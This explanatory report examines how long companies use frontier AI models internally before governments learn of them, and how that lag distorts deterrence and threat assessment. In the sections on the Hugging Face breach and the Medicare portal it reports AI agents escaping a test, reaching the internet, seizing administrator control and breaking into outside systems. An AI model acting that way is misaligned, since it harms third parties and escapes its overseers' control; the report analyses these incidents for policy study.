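# What governments know about the unreleased AI models of their own companies

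## How can a government not know what its own companies have built?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs each did one job. Private companies make nearly all frontier models, and most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and the United States produced 50 to China's 30. Governments buy frontier models, test some of them and regulate them to a degree, but mostly do not build them.

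The public learns about advances in frontier AI from product launches, but companies often make those advances well before a launch. An internal model is a frontier model that its developer runs or uses but has not made available outside the company. Internal use, which much of the literature calls internal deployment, is a developer's own use of a model, for example to write code or do AI research. A company's engineers may therefore work every day with a model that no customer, journalist or minister has seen.

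### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of data from across the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable connection strengths, which are changed whenever the program makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, alternating between adjusting and testing it until it meets their specification. They then integrate it into a working system with an interface, filters and tools such as web access. Finally, they deploy the system, and then monitor and update it.

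"Deployment" can mean releasing a system to outsiders or making it available only to the developer's own staff, and neither has to lead to the other. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, describes both models that a company uses internally before releasing them and models that are only ever used internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company may also go from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without any single moment that clearly counts as deployment. An official who asks a company when it started using a model may therefore not get a clear answer, even if the company wants to give one.

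The version a company uses internally can also differ from the one it releases. Companies train their products to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but they often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. Internal copies may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as access to the company's own code or the ability to start training runs. So even a government that has carefully tested the public product may have tested a more restricted version than the one the company's engineers use.

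### Why a company holds a model back

Testing accounts for part of the delay. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies ordinarily use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattacks and was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

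Companies also have reasons to keep a model internal after testing is finished. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour a frontier company has. A model that can do part of their work speeds up development of the next model, and that speedup may eventually be worth more than the revenue from selling access. Selling access would also give competitors the same help.

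Companies may also withhold a model to keep rivals from copying it. A rival that can query a model can try to distill it, which means training another model, usually a smaller one, on the stronger model's outputs. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to respond by keeping their large base models to themselves and selling cheaper models distilled from them. Outsiders would then have access only to the distilled models.

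It is hard to say how far companies will go in keeping their best models internal. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and 20% expected public release. These were guesses from a small group, and the interviewees also said that pressure to earn money from the models, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities work against secrecy. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they found only limited public evidence of what companies do. Companies do seem to commonly use frontier models for weeks or months before outsiders can try them, but the claim that they will stop releasing their best models altogether is a forecast.

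### The contrast with nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb reached the American government by a different route, although it began in a similar way. In 1939 and 1940, university physicists understood better than most officials what splitting uranium might make possible, and some of them began withholding their own papers. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that in April 1940 an admiral observing a government committee on uranium suggested that the scientists, rather than the government, impose whatever censorship they felt necessary.

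That arrangement did not last. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime science effort, briefed President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt decided to speed up the work. The Army took responsibility for it in June 1942. From then on the state commissioned the research, ran the project and decided who could know what.

After the war, Congress made state control permanent with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which provided for government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material. The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that legal controls apply as soon as someone works the information out, without any official decision. These controls can also apply to a private company's own research. According to Quist, no other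 American information has this status. Ordinary national security information becomes classified only when an authorised official determines that it qualifies, and officials cannot do that for a result they don't know about.

Private companies lead AI development, so a government has to find a way to learn what they have built. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led, and with the early internet, which came out of Pentagon-funded research. Private firms have dominated AI since the rise of deep learning, the training method behind today's models, and the private sector owns almost 94% of the computing power located in the United States. A company's managers decide when to train a model, who may use it and whom to tell, and what they learn about it starts as a trade secret.

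The state can see more even of civilian nuclear power, which private firms also operate, than it can of AI. Kwon and Casper note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site, with real-time access to monitoring data. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier AI models in August 2026, but it is voluntary, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported the following month that the government had not published it. The American government can ask companies about their models, and they often answer, but it starts from what they choose to tell it.

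### Why release produces information

A company that releases a model loses control over what other people find out about it. Kwon and Casper list the sources of information that a release makes available: the model's appearance on the market, reports from users, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Users try the model on tasks that the developer never thought of, and they complain in public when it fails. Competitors compare the model with their own products and have an incentive to publicise its weaknesses. A government analyst needs no legal authority to read all this, or to buy a subscription and try the model. Because these sources do not depend on the developer's goodwill, they can also be used to check its claims.

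According to Kwon and Casper, internal use generates no such signals. Information leaves the company only when the company decides to disclose it.

Some information about unreleased models does get out, because employees talk and companies sometimes announce what a model has done. In 2025 the public learned that an experimental OpenAI model had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that August that the model's release was still months away. A defence ministry could learn from such an announcement that a strong model existed and that it was very good at competition mathematics, the skill the company had chosen to publicise. The ministry would still not know whether the same model could find unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

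Legal powers to demand documents only partly solve this problem. Officials must know what to request and from whom, and Kwon and Casper observe that officials tend to lack this knowledge when a model is purely internal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also identifies internally deployed systems as an area where policymakers and the public know particularly little.

### Three ways of not knowing

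"The government does not know" can describe at least three situations, which need different remedies. The examples that begin with "suppose" are invented.

**Officials do not know that the model exists.** Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and gives it to 200 of its engineers. It does not announce the model, and no reporting deadline has arrived. In May a ministry publishes a review of the country's AI capabilities. The ministry has looked at everything visible to it and nobody has deceived it, but the strongest model in the review is a product from the previous autumn.

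**Officials know that the model exists but not what it can do.** Suppose a developer phones a government testing agency to say that it is using a new model internally and that the model is "a good deal better at coding". This is true, but it is of very little use to the agency, which has no access to the model. Six weeks later, the developer's own security staff discover that the model can break into a type of network that government analysts had rated as safe.

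To close this gap, governments need more than a list of model names. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the necessary information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Developers may not have some of this information yet when officials ask. Stix and colleagues speculate that developers may discover much of what an internal model can do by using it, and only after something has gone wrong. The information can also go out of date. An internal model has no outside customers who need it to stay the same, so its developer can keep retraining it and connecting it to new tools. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily throughout February. By March, the system may be substantially different from the one the company assessed.

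**An agency's findings may not reach the leader.** Suppose government testers have had full access to a model for a month. Only people with the right security clearance (an official finding that a person may receive classified information) can read their report, and a deputy secretary intends to include it in the next quarterly summary. Before that summary comes out, the head of government discusses AI with a rival at a summit without knowing what the testers found.

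This last situation has a famous precedent in the Manhattan Project, the state's own programme to build the atomic bomb. State ownership guaranteed that somebody in the government understood the bomb, but not that the president did. The project gave each person only the information their own job required, and Quist writes that relatively few people even at the highest levels of government knew its purpose before Hiroshima. Harry Truman became vice president in January 1945. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*, he did not learn that the project existed until the day after Roosevelt died on 12 April, when the project was almost three years old. On 24 April the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him for a talk about "a highly secret matter" (Stimson 1945, *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*). Stimson explained that he had mentioned the subject shortly after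 Truman took office but had not pressed it because of the pressure the new president was under. The full briefing took place the next day and lasted forty-five minutes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

The information lag is the time between a model's first internal use and when a given official learns what it can do. In the same country, it can be two weeks for a tester and eight months for a prime minister, so it makes little sense to ask how far behind "the government" is.

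### Why a leader needs a picture of the home side

Leaders rely on their understanding of AI both to influence rivals and to judge them. A deterrent signal is a statement or act meant to persuade a rival that some step would do it more harm than good, such as a warning that a cyberattack on the power grid will bring a response in kind. The warning implies that the sender has certain abilities, and a sender who is wrong about them may threaten too little, or promise a defence that the newest models can already breach.

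A threat assessment is a government's estimate of what rivals can do and intend. Governments usually make one by comparing rivals with their own side, so a mistake about either side makes the comparison wrong. Suppose analysts correctly find that a rival's best model matches one that a domestic company released four months ago, and they report a four-month lead. If that company now has an internal model representing another six months of progress, the lead is closer to ten months, even though everything the analysts found about the rival was correct. The rival may also have internal models, which would shrink the lead by an amount that is even harder to find out.

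## How far ahead are internal models, and when were governments told?

Companies rarely announce when their staff start using a new model. Outsiders usually learn the date later, from a company safety document or from an investigation after something goes wrong. Dates made public since 2022 allow rough estimates for a few periods of internal use, ranging from about four weeks to at least six months. Most of these estimates are minimums, because internal use had usually begun before the earliest date that outsiders can establish.

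### Periods of internal use since 2022

GPT-4 is the oldest case with usable dates. OpenAI had the model for at least six months before releasing it in March 2023, and spent that time on safety work. ChatGPT became famous during those months, but it ran on an older, weaker model. An official who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 to find out what AI could do was using a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

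Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanied the model's announcement, states that an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. The document is dated 7 April, exactly six weeks later. In April, Anthropic gave access only to a number of organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work, so most outsiders had to wait longer.

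The dates for two OpenAI models are known because of an accident. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of a test inside OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. The earliest activity the report links to this model dates from late June, and OpenAI shut the model down on 25 July.

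The same report mentions a different internal model that was being tested on 19 July and belongs to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product. More than six weeks later, on 3 September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) described Astra as close to release. The family was therefore more than six weeks old by 3 September, but Astra may have been newer, because the model tested in July had different post-training.

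Nobody outside the companies can tell how old the models behind the mathematical results of late 2026 are. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December Anthropic posted an internal model's proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes papers dated 4 December that contain an internal OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Both companies must have had their models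 for some time before publishing, since the results come with computer-checkable versions, but neither has said how long.

| Model | Earliest known internal use | What outsiders got | Known internal period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2022 | Public release in March 2023 | At least six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | Access for selected partners, announced 7 April 2026 | Six weeks |
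| Research model in the Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Late June 2026 | No access; OpenAI shut it down on 25 July 2026 | At least four weeks |
| Astra family (OpenAI) | 19 July 2026 | Astra still unreleased on 3 September 2026 | At least six weeks |
| Models behind the mathematical results of November and December 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Not public | Papers and proofs, without access to the models | Unknown |

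This sample is skewed because every model in it came to public attention through a launch, an accident or a spectacular result. A model that a company used quietly for a year and then retired would not appear. The table also measures how long outsiders waited, which differs from the information lag because some officials hear about a model while it is still internal. Finding out when they heard requires going through the cases one at a time.

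### Mythos Preview

Before its staff had used Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected it to be a strong model. Early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In testing, Mythos Preview then found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

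According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the company's previously observed trend. An analyst who took the best public Claude model in March and added the usual rate of progress would therefore have guessed too low. The company's latest Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, would not have helped much. The strongest model it discussed was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable.

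Some officials did know about the model before the announcement. Anthropic gave it to outside testers, "including government organizations", to examine risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the model. Its summary of this testing does not name the organisations or give the dates of their access, so a government body might have had the model for five weeks before the announcement or for five days.

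Anthropic decided when to announce the model and who could use it. It says that its decision to withhold general access did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it has set for itself.

The announcement seems to have had more effect in Washington than anything officials learned beforehand. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* calls Mythos the first model to "trigger panic" and describes a White House that had spent a year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety measures and was now considering a formal government role in vetting new models. The testers' findings may not have reached policymakers, or policymakers may have had them and acted only when the public had them too. The published evidence does not settle which happened.

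About two months before the Axios article, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. At about the same time, Anthropic's engineers were getting access to Mythos Preview, the most capable model the company had ever trained.

The internal model's lead was short-lived, however. Axios judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities by the time of the article.

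### The Hugging Face breach

Different people at OpenAI noticed different parts of the problem at different times. According to the company's own chronology, the first unexpected behaviour occurred on 8 May, during training runs. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of part of the research infrastructure. OpenAI took that part offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

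The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's investigators did not realise until 20 July, after a further alert, that their own agents were probably responsible. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

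OpenAI disclosed the incident eight weeks after the internal team's observation in May, a little over three weeks after the June alert, and one day after it connected its models to the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasizes May. That is fair as a criticism of how OpenAI handled warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the chronology shows that OpenAI failed to put its own information together, not that it hid an attack for two months. A duty to report incidents promptly would not have produced a report in May, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that there was an incident.

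The US government seems to have learned of the break-in before OpenAI did. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the FBI had received an alert before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own model, so it could not have told the bureau. OpenAI's account of its initial response gives dates for its contacts with Hugging Face and with JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited, but none for a first contact with a government agency.

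OpenAI chose the date of its disclosure, though Hugging Face's announcement five days earlier had put it under pressure. The rest came out in stages. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers gave a conference talk in August that traced the episode back to early May. OpenAI's technical report, which Axios covered on 26 August in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), made the missed alerts public. It does not name the research model, and it refers to another affected company only as "Organization 1".

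Members of Congress were still asking for information in September. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the incident on the 10th. Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. His letter does not prove that the agencies had none of this information, because a senator may not know what a company has told them in confidence. Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned meetings with officials in Washington in late July as part of an effort to brief policymakers on the company's latest advanced model.

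This case is especially useful because the government was paying close attention to OpenAI at the time. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first request of its kind. Officials therefore knew about an unreleased OpenAI model, but it was a product being prepared for launch. The research model that did most of the damage two weeks later was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in that product line, but it had no launch date, so there was no launch to negotiate. The voluntary review arrangement that followed in August may leave the same gap, since Nolan reports that the government asked companies for models as close to launch as possible.

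### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Australia is not OpenAI's home country, but the case is useful because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages, which let readers trace the news from the company to the prime minister's office.

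Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from those documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff read the message the following afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox. They began to verify the claim after the weekend and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

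The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not yet identified the incident. For the next 29, the company knew and did not tell Australia, and for the last nine, the information was somewhere inside the Australian government. A faster agency could have saved a week or so, but more than half the delay came from OpenAI's slowness in examining its own logs.

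OpenAI chose when to notify the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, the company said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The post also reports that Altman met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, and that Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may have decided not to mention it, or his staff may not have told him, in which case the information was also delayed within OpenAI.

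The Australian government controlled the public announcement, although Information Age found that government staff worried OpenAI might speak first. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the news on 24 September, along with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's criticism of the company's response. Four days later, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October (*OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, The Straits Times, 2026).

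Information Age describes the agent only as internal and lacking the usual safeguards of public models. An Australian official would need to know which model it was to find out what else it could do, and a description of the breach does not identify the model.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The companies did better in the most recent case. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. The companies say that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

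Other evidence supports the claim that the government heard before the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting the most sensitive American networks, called for the move to the newer standards to be accelerated immediately and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Caputo and colleagues report that when the joint statement appeared three days later, the White House amplified it and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, stressed the importance of cooperation between the companies and the government. Officials who felt that the companies had told them late could have said so, as Albanese did. But they also had a strong reason to present a united front while markets were nervous, so their silence is only weak evidence that the companies reported promptly.

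The government's messages on 2 December seemed at first to conflict. Eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the NSA's urgent call. But in a separate statement, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Both statements can be true. Replacing a large organisation's cryptography can take years, so it makes sense to start long before anyone can exploit a weakness. But readers had to work that out for themselves, and Anthropic's announcement two days earlier of a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards made it harder. Caputo and colleagues write that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

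The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, and they decline to give exact dates of discovery. They do not explain why they withhold the dates, but one plausible reason is that dates would help a rival work out which generation of models is strong enough to find such weaknesses. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check the word "promptly". The statement is consistent with Anthropic having found its weakness in late November and told the government within days, or having found it in August and not reported it until November. Officials who received the reports may well know which is true.

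Even a prompt report of this kind covers a finding, but not necessarily the model that made it. The US government learned that certain cryptography was weak, but the joint statement does not say how much the government learned about what else the models could do.

### Internal models at work on AI research

In 2025 Stix and colleagues collected early signs that companies were using AI in their own technical work. Google, for example, was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. Writing code is only one part of research, though, and evidence on the other parts was limited until 2026.

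When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it assessed whether the model could compress two years of AI progress into one, a threshold in its safety policy. It concluded that the model could not, but said it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces passages that give Anthropic's reasoning. The people behind the advances that produced Mythos Preview told Anthropic in interviews that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company admits that it can offer little public evidence for this, because the details would reveal its research.

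According to the same passages, several staff members claimed in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview that it had independently made a major research contribution, but these claims did not hold up on closer inspection. An official briefed in early March, with almost no delay, might therefore have come away with an exaggerated idea of what the model could do.

AI's share of the work has since grown quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to judge the work of models, and Claude could lead more research without speeding up the whole field. Still, if internal models shorten the time between generations, officials' information will go out of date faster, even if it arrives as quickly as before.

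### How a lag turns into an error

If a capability doubles every T months and an official's information is L months old, the official's estimate is too low by a factor of 2^(L/T). For example, if the information is one doubling time old, the real figure is twice the official's estimate.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures how quickly AI models are improving at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The models worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent carried out every model's experiments, so differences in programming skill had little effect on the results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how efficiently the models used computing power with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since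 December 2025.

If the doubling time T is three months, the six weeks that Mythos Preview was internal correspond to a factor of 2^(1.5/3), or about 1.4. A six-month lag corresponds to a factor of 2^(6/3), or 4. The table also includes slower doubling times, and lags of two weeks for a government tester and eight months for a prime minister.

| Age of the official's information | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
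|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 weeks | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 months | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

At the fastest rate, the tester is off by about 10% and the prime minister by a factor of more than six. At the slowest rate, even the prime minister's error is modest. Whether a delay of a few months matters therefore depends heavily on how fast the ability is improving, so it is risky to call any particular lag acceptable in general.

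An official who knows both numbers can correct for the lag by multiplying, but officials usually know neither. For instance, an outside analyst cannot calculate L for the models that made the cryptographic discoveries, because the companies refused to date those discoveries. The correction also assumes steady growth. If a new model jumps above the trend, as Mythos Preview did, the formula underestimates the error just after the jump, when an accurate estimate is most valuable.

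### Why one measure is not enough

TasteVal measures how efficiently a model uses computing power when it chooses experiments, so the factor of 4 does not mean that internal models are four times as capable as an official with six-month-old information believes. A model that needs half as much computing power for the same result has not become twice as good at medicine or translation, and for many abilities "twice as good" has no clear meaning. Some tests have a maximum score, so results stop rising while models keep improving. Other abilities matter mainly once they pass a threshold. A model that almost manages to break into a network is of little use to an attacker, but a slight improvement may make it very useful.

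Mythos Preview shows how unevenly a model's abilities can develop. Anthropic reported a striking leap in its cyber capabilities. But in the company's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, the model had a profile "effectively similar" to that of its predecessors, despite being more capable. An official who inferred one risk from the other would have either overestimated the danger from these weapons or missed the leap in cyber capabilities.

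Tests of a model are an even weaker guide to military capability. A model that can find flaws in software gives a state an offensive option only if the state has access to the model, people who know how to use it and a way into the networks that matter, and if the rival has not already repaired the flaws. A model that can disprove a famous conjecture in topology may also be good at breaking codes, but the mathematical result alone does not establish that, and it is even weaker evidence that the model could plan a supply route or fly a drone. An analyst who wants to apply the formula to a military question needs a doubling time for the particular ability involved, but governments and companies are unlikely to publish tests of how well a model can attack a specific rival's networks.

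## How does a leader's outdated picture distort deterrence and threat assessment?

An outdated estimate of AI does harm when leaders use it to decide whom to threaten, how much to concede and what to promise. Researchers have studied for decades how mistaken beliefs lead to conflict, but they have mostly studied mistakes about the other side. A leader who does not know what domestic companies have built is also mistaken about their own side.

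### Threats, misperception and private information

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shaped modern thinking about deterrence, pointed out that a person who makes a threat usually commits to doing something they would rather not do when the time comes, such as going to war over a small island. The threat works only if the other side believes that the person could and would do it anyway. Leaders normally know whether they could carry out a threat, but with AI they may not.

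In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that decision-makers fit new information into the picture they already have. A president whose picture of AI comes from a public chatbot may therefore dismiss a report of a much stronger model as salesmanship. Jervis also proposed that governments tend to see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are. If so, a rival will tend to assume that the White House knows whatever an American company knows.

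Mistakes about one's own side have had less attention than mistakes about other states. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) lists misperceptions of adversaries and third states as the kinds most directly relevant to war, but does not list a state's misperception of its own capabilities.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of how private information leads to war. Because war is costly, two states should both prefer to agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce. In Fearon's illustration, two parties divide $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

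Fearon argues that two rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if their expectations are incompatible, at least one must know something the other does not. They could in principle share that information and find a deal. But a state that wants good terms has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so the other side has a reason to ignore what it says.

Some kinds of strength are also hard to reveal without losing them. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan could not use this knowledge to get a better offer, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims and explaining how it planned to win would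 have made winning less likely.

### When leaders do not know their own strength

In this account, leaders know more about their own forces than foreigners do. That assumption is reasonable for an army that the state raises and trains, but less so for an ability that exists only inside a private company. Two formal models drop it in different ways.

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to another when neither initially knows how strong the receiver is. The receiver can secretly spend resources to find out. If learning takes so many resources that the receiver never does it, war never happens, because both sides share the same uncertainty and the proposer offers just enough for the receiver to accept. If learning takes few resources, the receiver always learns, and it fights whenever it finds that it is too strong to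 accept the offer.

The risk of war is highest when the cost of learning is moderate. The proposer then cannot tell whether the receiver has learned its own strength. When uncertainty is high relative to the costs of war, the proposer sometimes makes an offer so low that only a receiver that knows it is weak would accept it. A receiver that has learned nothing rejects the offer. Secret learning can therefore prevent or cause a war, depending on what the receiver learns.

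A government that sets up a confidential office to test its companies' AI models is in a similar position to the receiver. But in this theoretical model, ignorance preserves peace only if both sides are ignorant. The rival in the model has no way to discover the receiver's strength, whereas a real rival could use spies to find out.

*War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021), marked "extremely preliminary draft", considers a case in which state B knows exactly how strong state A is, but A's own leader does not. The leader relies on an intelligence agency that knows the truth but is keener on war than the leader. The agency admits when A is hopelessly weak, because it does not want to lose a war either, but it reports "high" whether A's strength is high or only medium. The leader cannot tell which is true and may gamble on a tough demand. If A's strength is only medium, B refuses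 and they fight, even though A's leader had no uncertainty about B. When the agency wants the same things as the leader, it can report honestly and the two states reach a deal.

Davis made this assumption to isolate the effect but calls it implausible, because another state would rarely know more about A than A's own leaders do. The assumption is more plausible for frontier AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, so a capable foreign intelligence service might learn about an internal model before the company's own government does. The company could also take the place of Davis's biased agency. A company looking for government contracts has a reason to call its model extremely capable whether or not it is, and a company that fears regulation has a reason to play down what its model can do.

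### A worked example

Suppose that states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and that each would suffer losses worth 0.1 if they fought over it. A's leader estimates A's chance of winning at *a*, and B's leader estimates A's chance at *b*. A expects to get *a* − 0.1 from fighting and will not settle for less. B expects to get (1 − *b*) − 0.1, so it will give A at most *b* + 0.1. They can reach a deal only if *a* − 0.1 ≤ *b* + 0.1, which means A's estimate can exceed B's by at most 0.2, their combined losses from fighting.

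At first, A's true chance of winning a war is 0.5, and both leaders know it. Then a company in A trains an internal model that raises that chance to 0.75. These numbers are illustrative, since there is no established way to turn a model's test results into a chance of winning a war.

| What the leaders believe | A's minimum | B's maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows about the model | 0.40 | 0.60 | Deal, for example at 0.5 |
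| Only B knows, through spying | 0.40 | 0.85 | Deal, but A may accept too little |
| Only A knows | 0.65 | 0.60 | No deal |
| Both know | 0.65 | 0.85 | Deal, on better terms for A |
| A believes a company's boast, but the true chance is still 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | No deal |

If neither leader knows about the model, they can settle at 0.5, but the deal may not last. Once officials brief A's leader, the minimum A will accept rises to 0.65 and A wants to reopen the deal. This looks to B like A is going back on its word for no visible reason.

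If only B knows, there is no war, but A may settle for too little. It might accept 0.5 when B would have conceded up to 0.85 and fighting would have brought A 0.65 on average. B also has a reason to get the agreement signed before A's leader finds out.

**Briefing one leader in secret can widen the disagreement between the two.** While neither leader knows about an unreleased model, both are wrong by the same amount and can settle. A secret briefing corrects only leader A's estimate, so the two no longer agree closely enough to settle. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* reaches a related result, that reducing misperception can make a nuclear crisis less stable.

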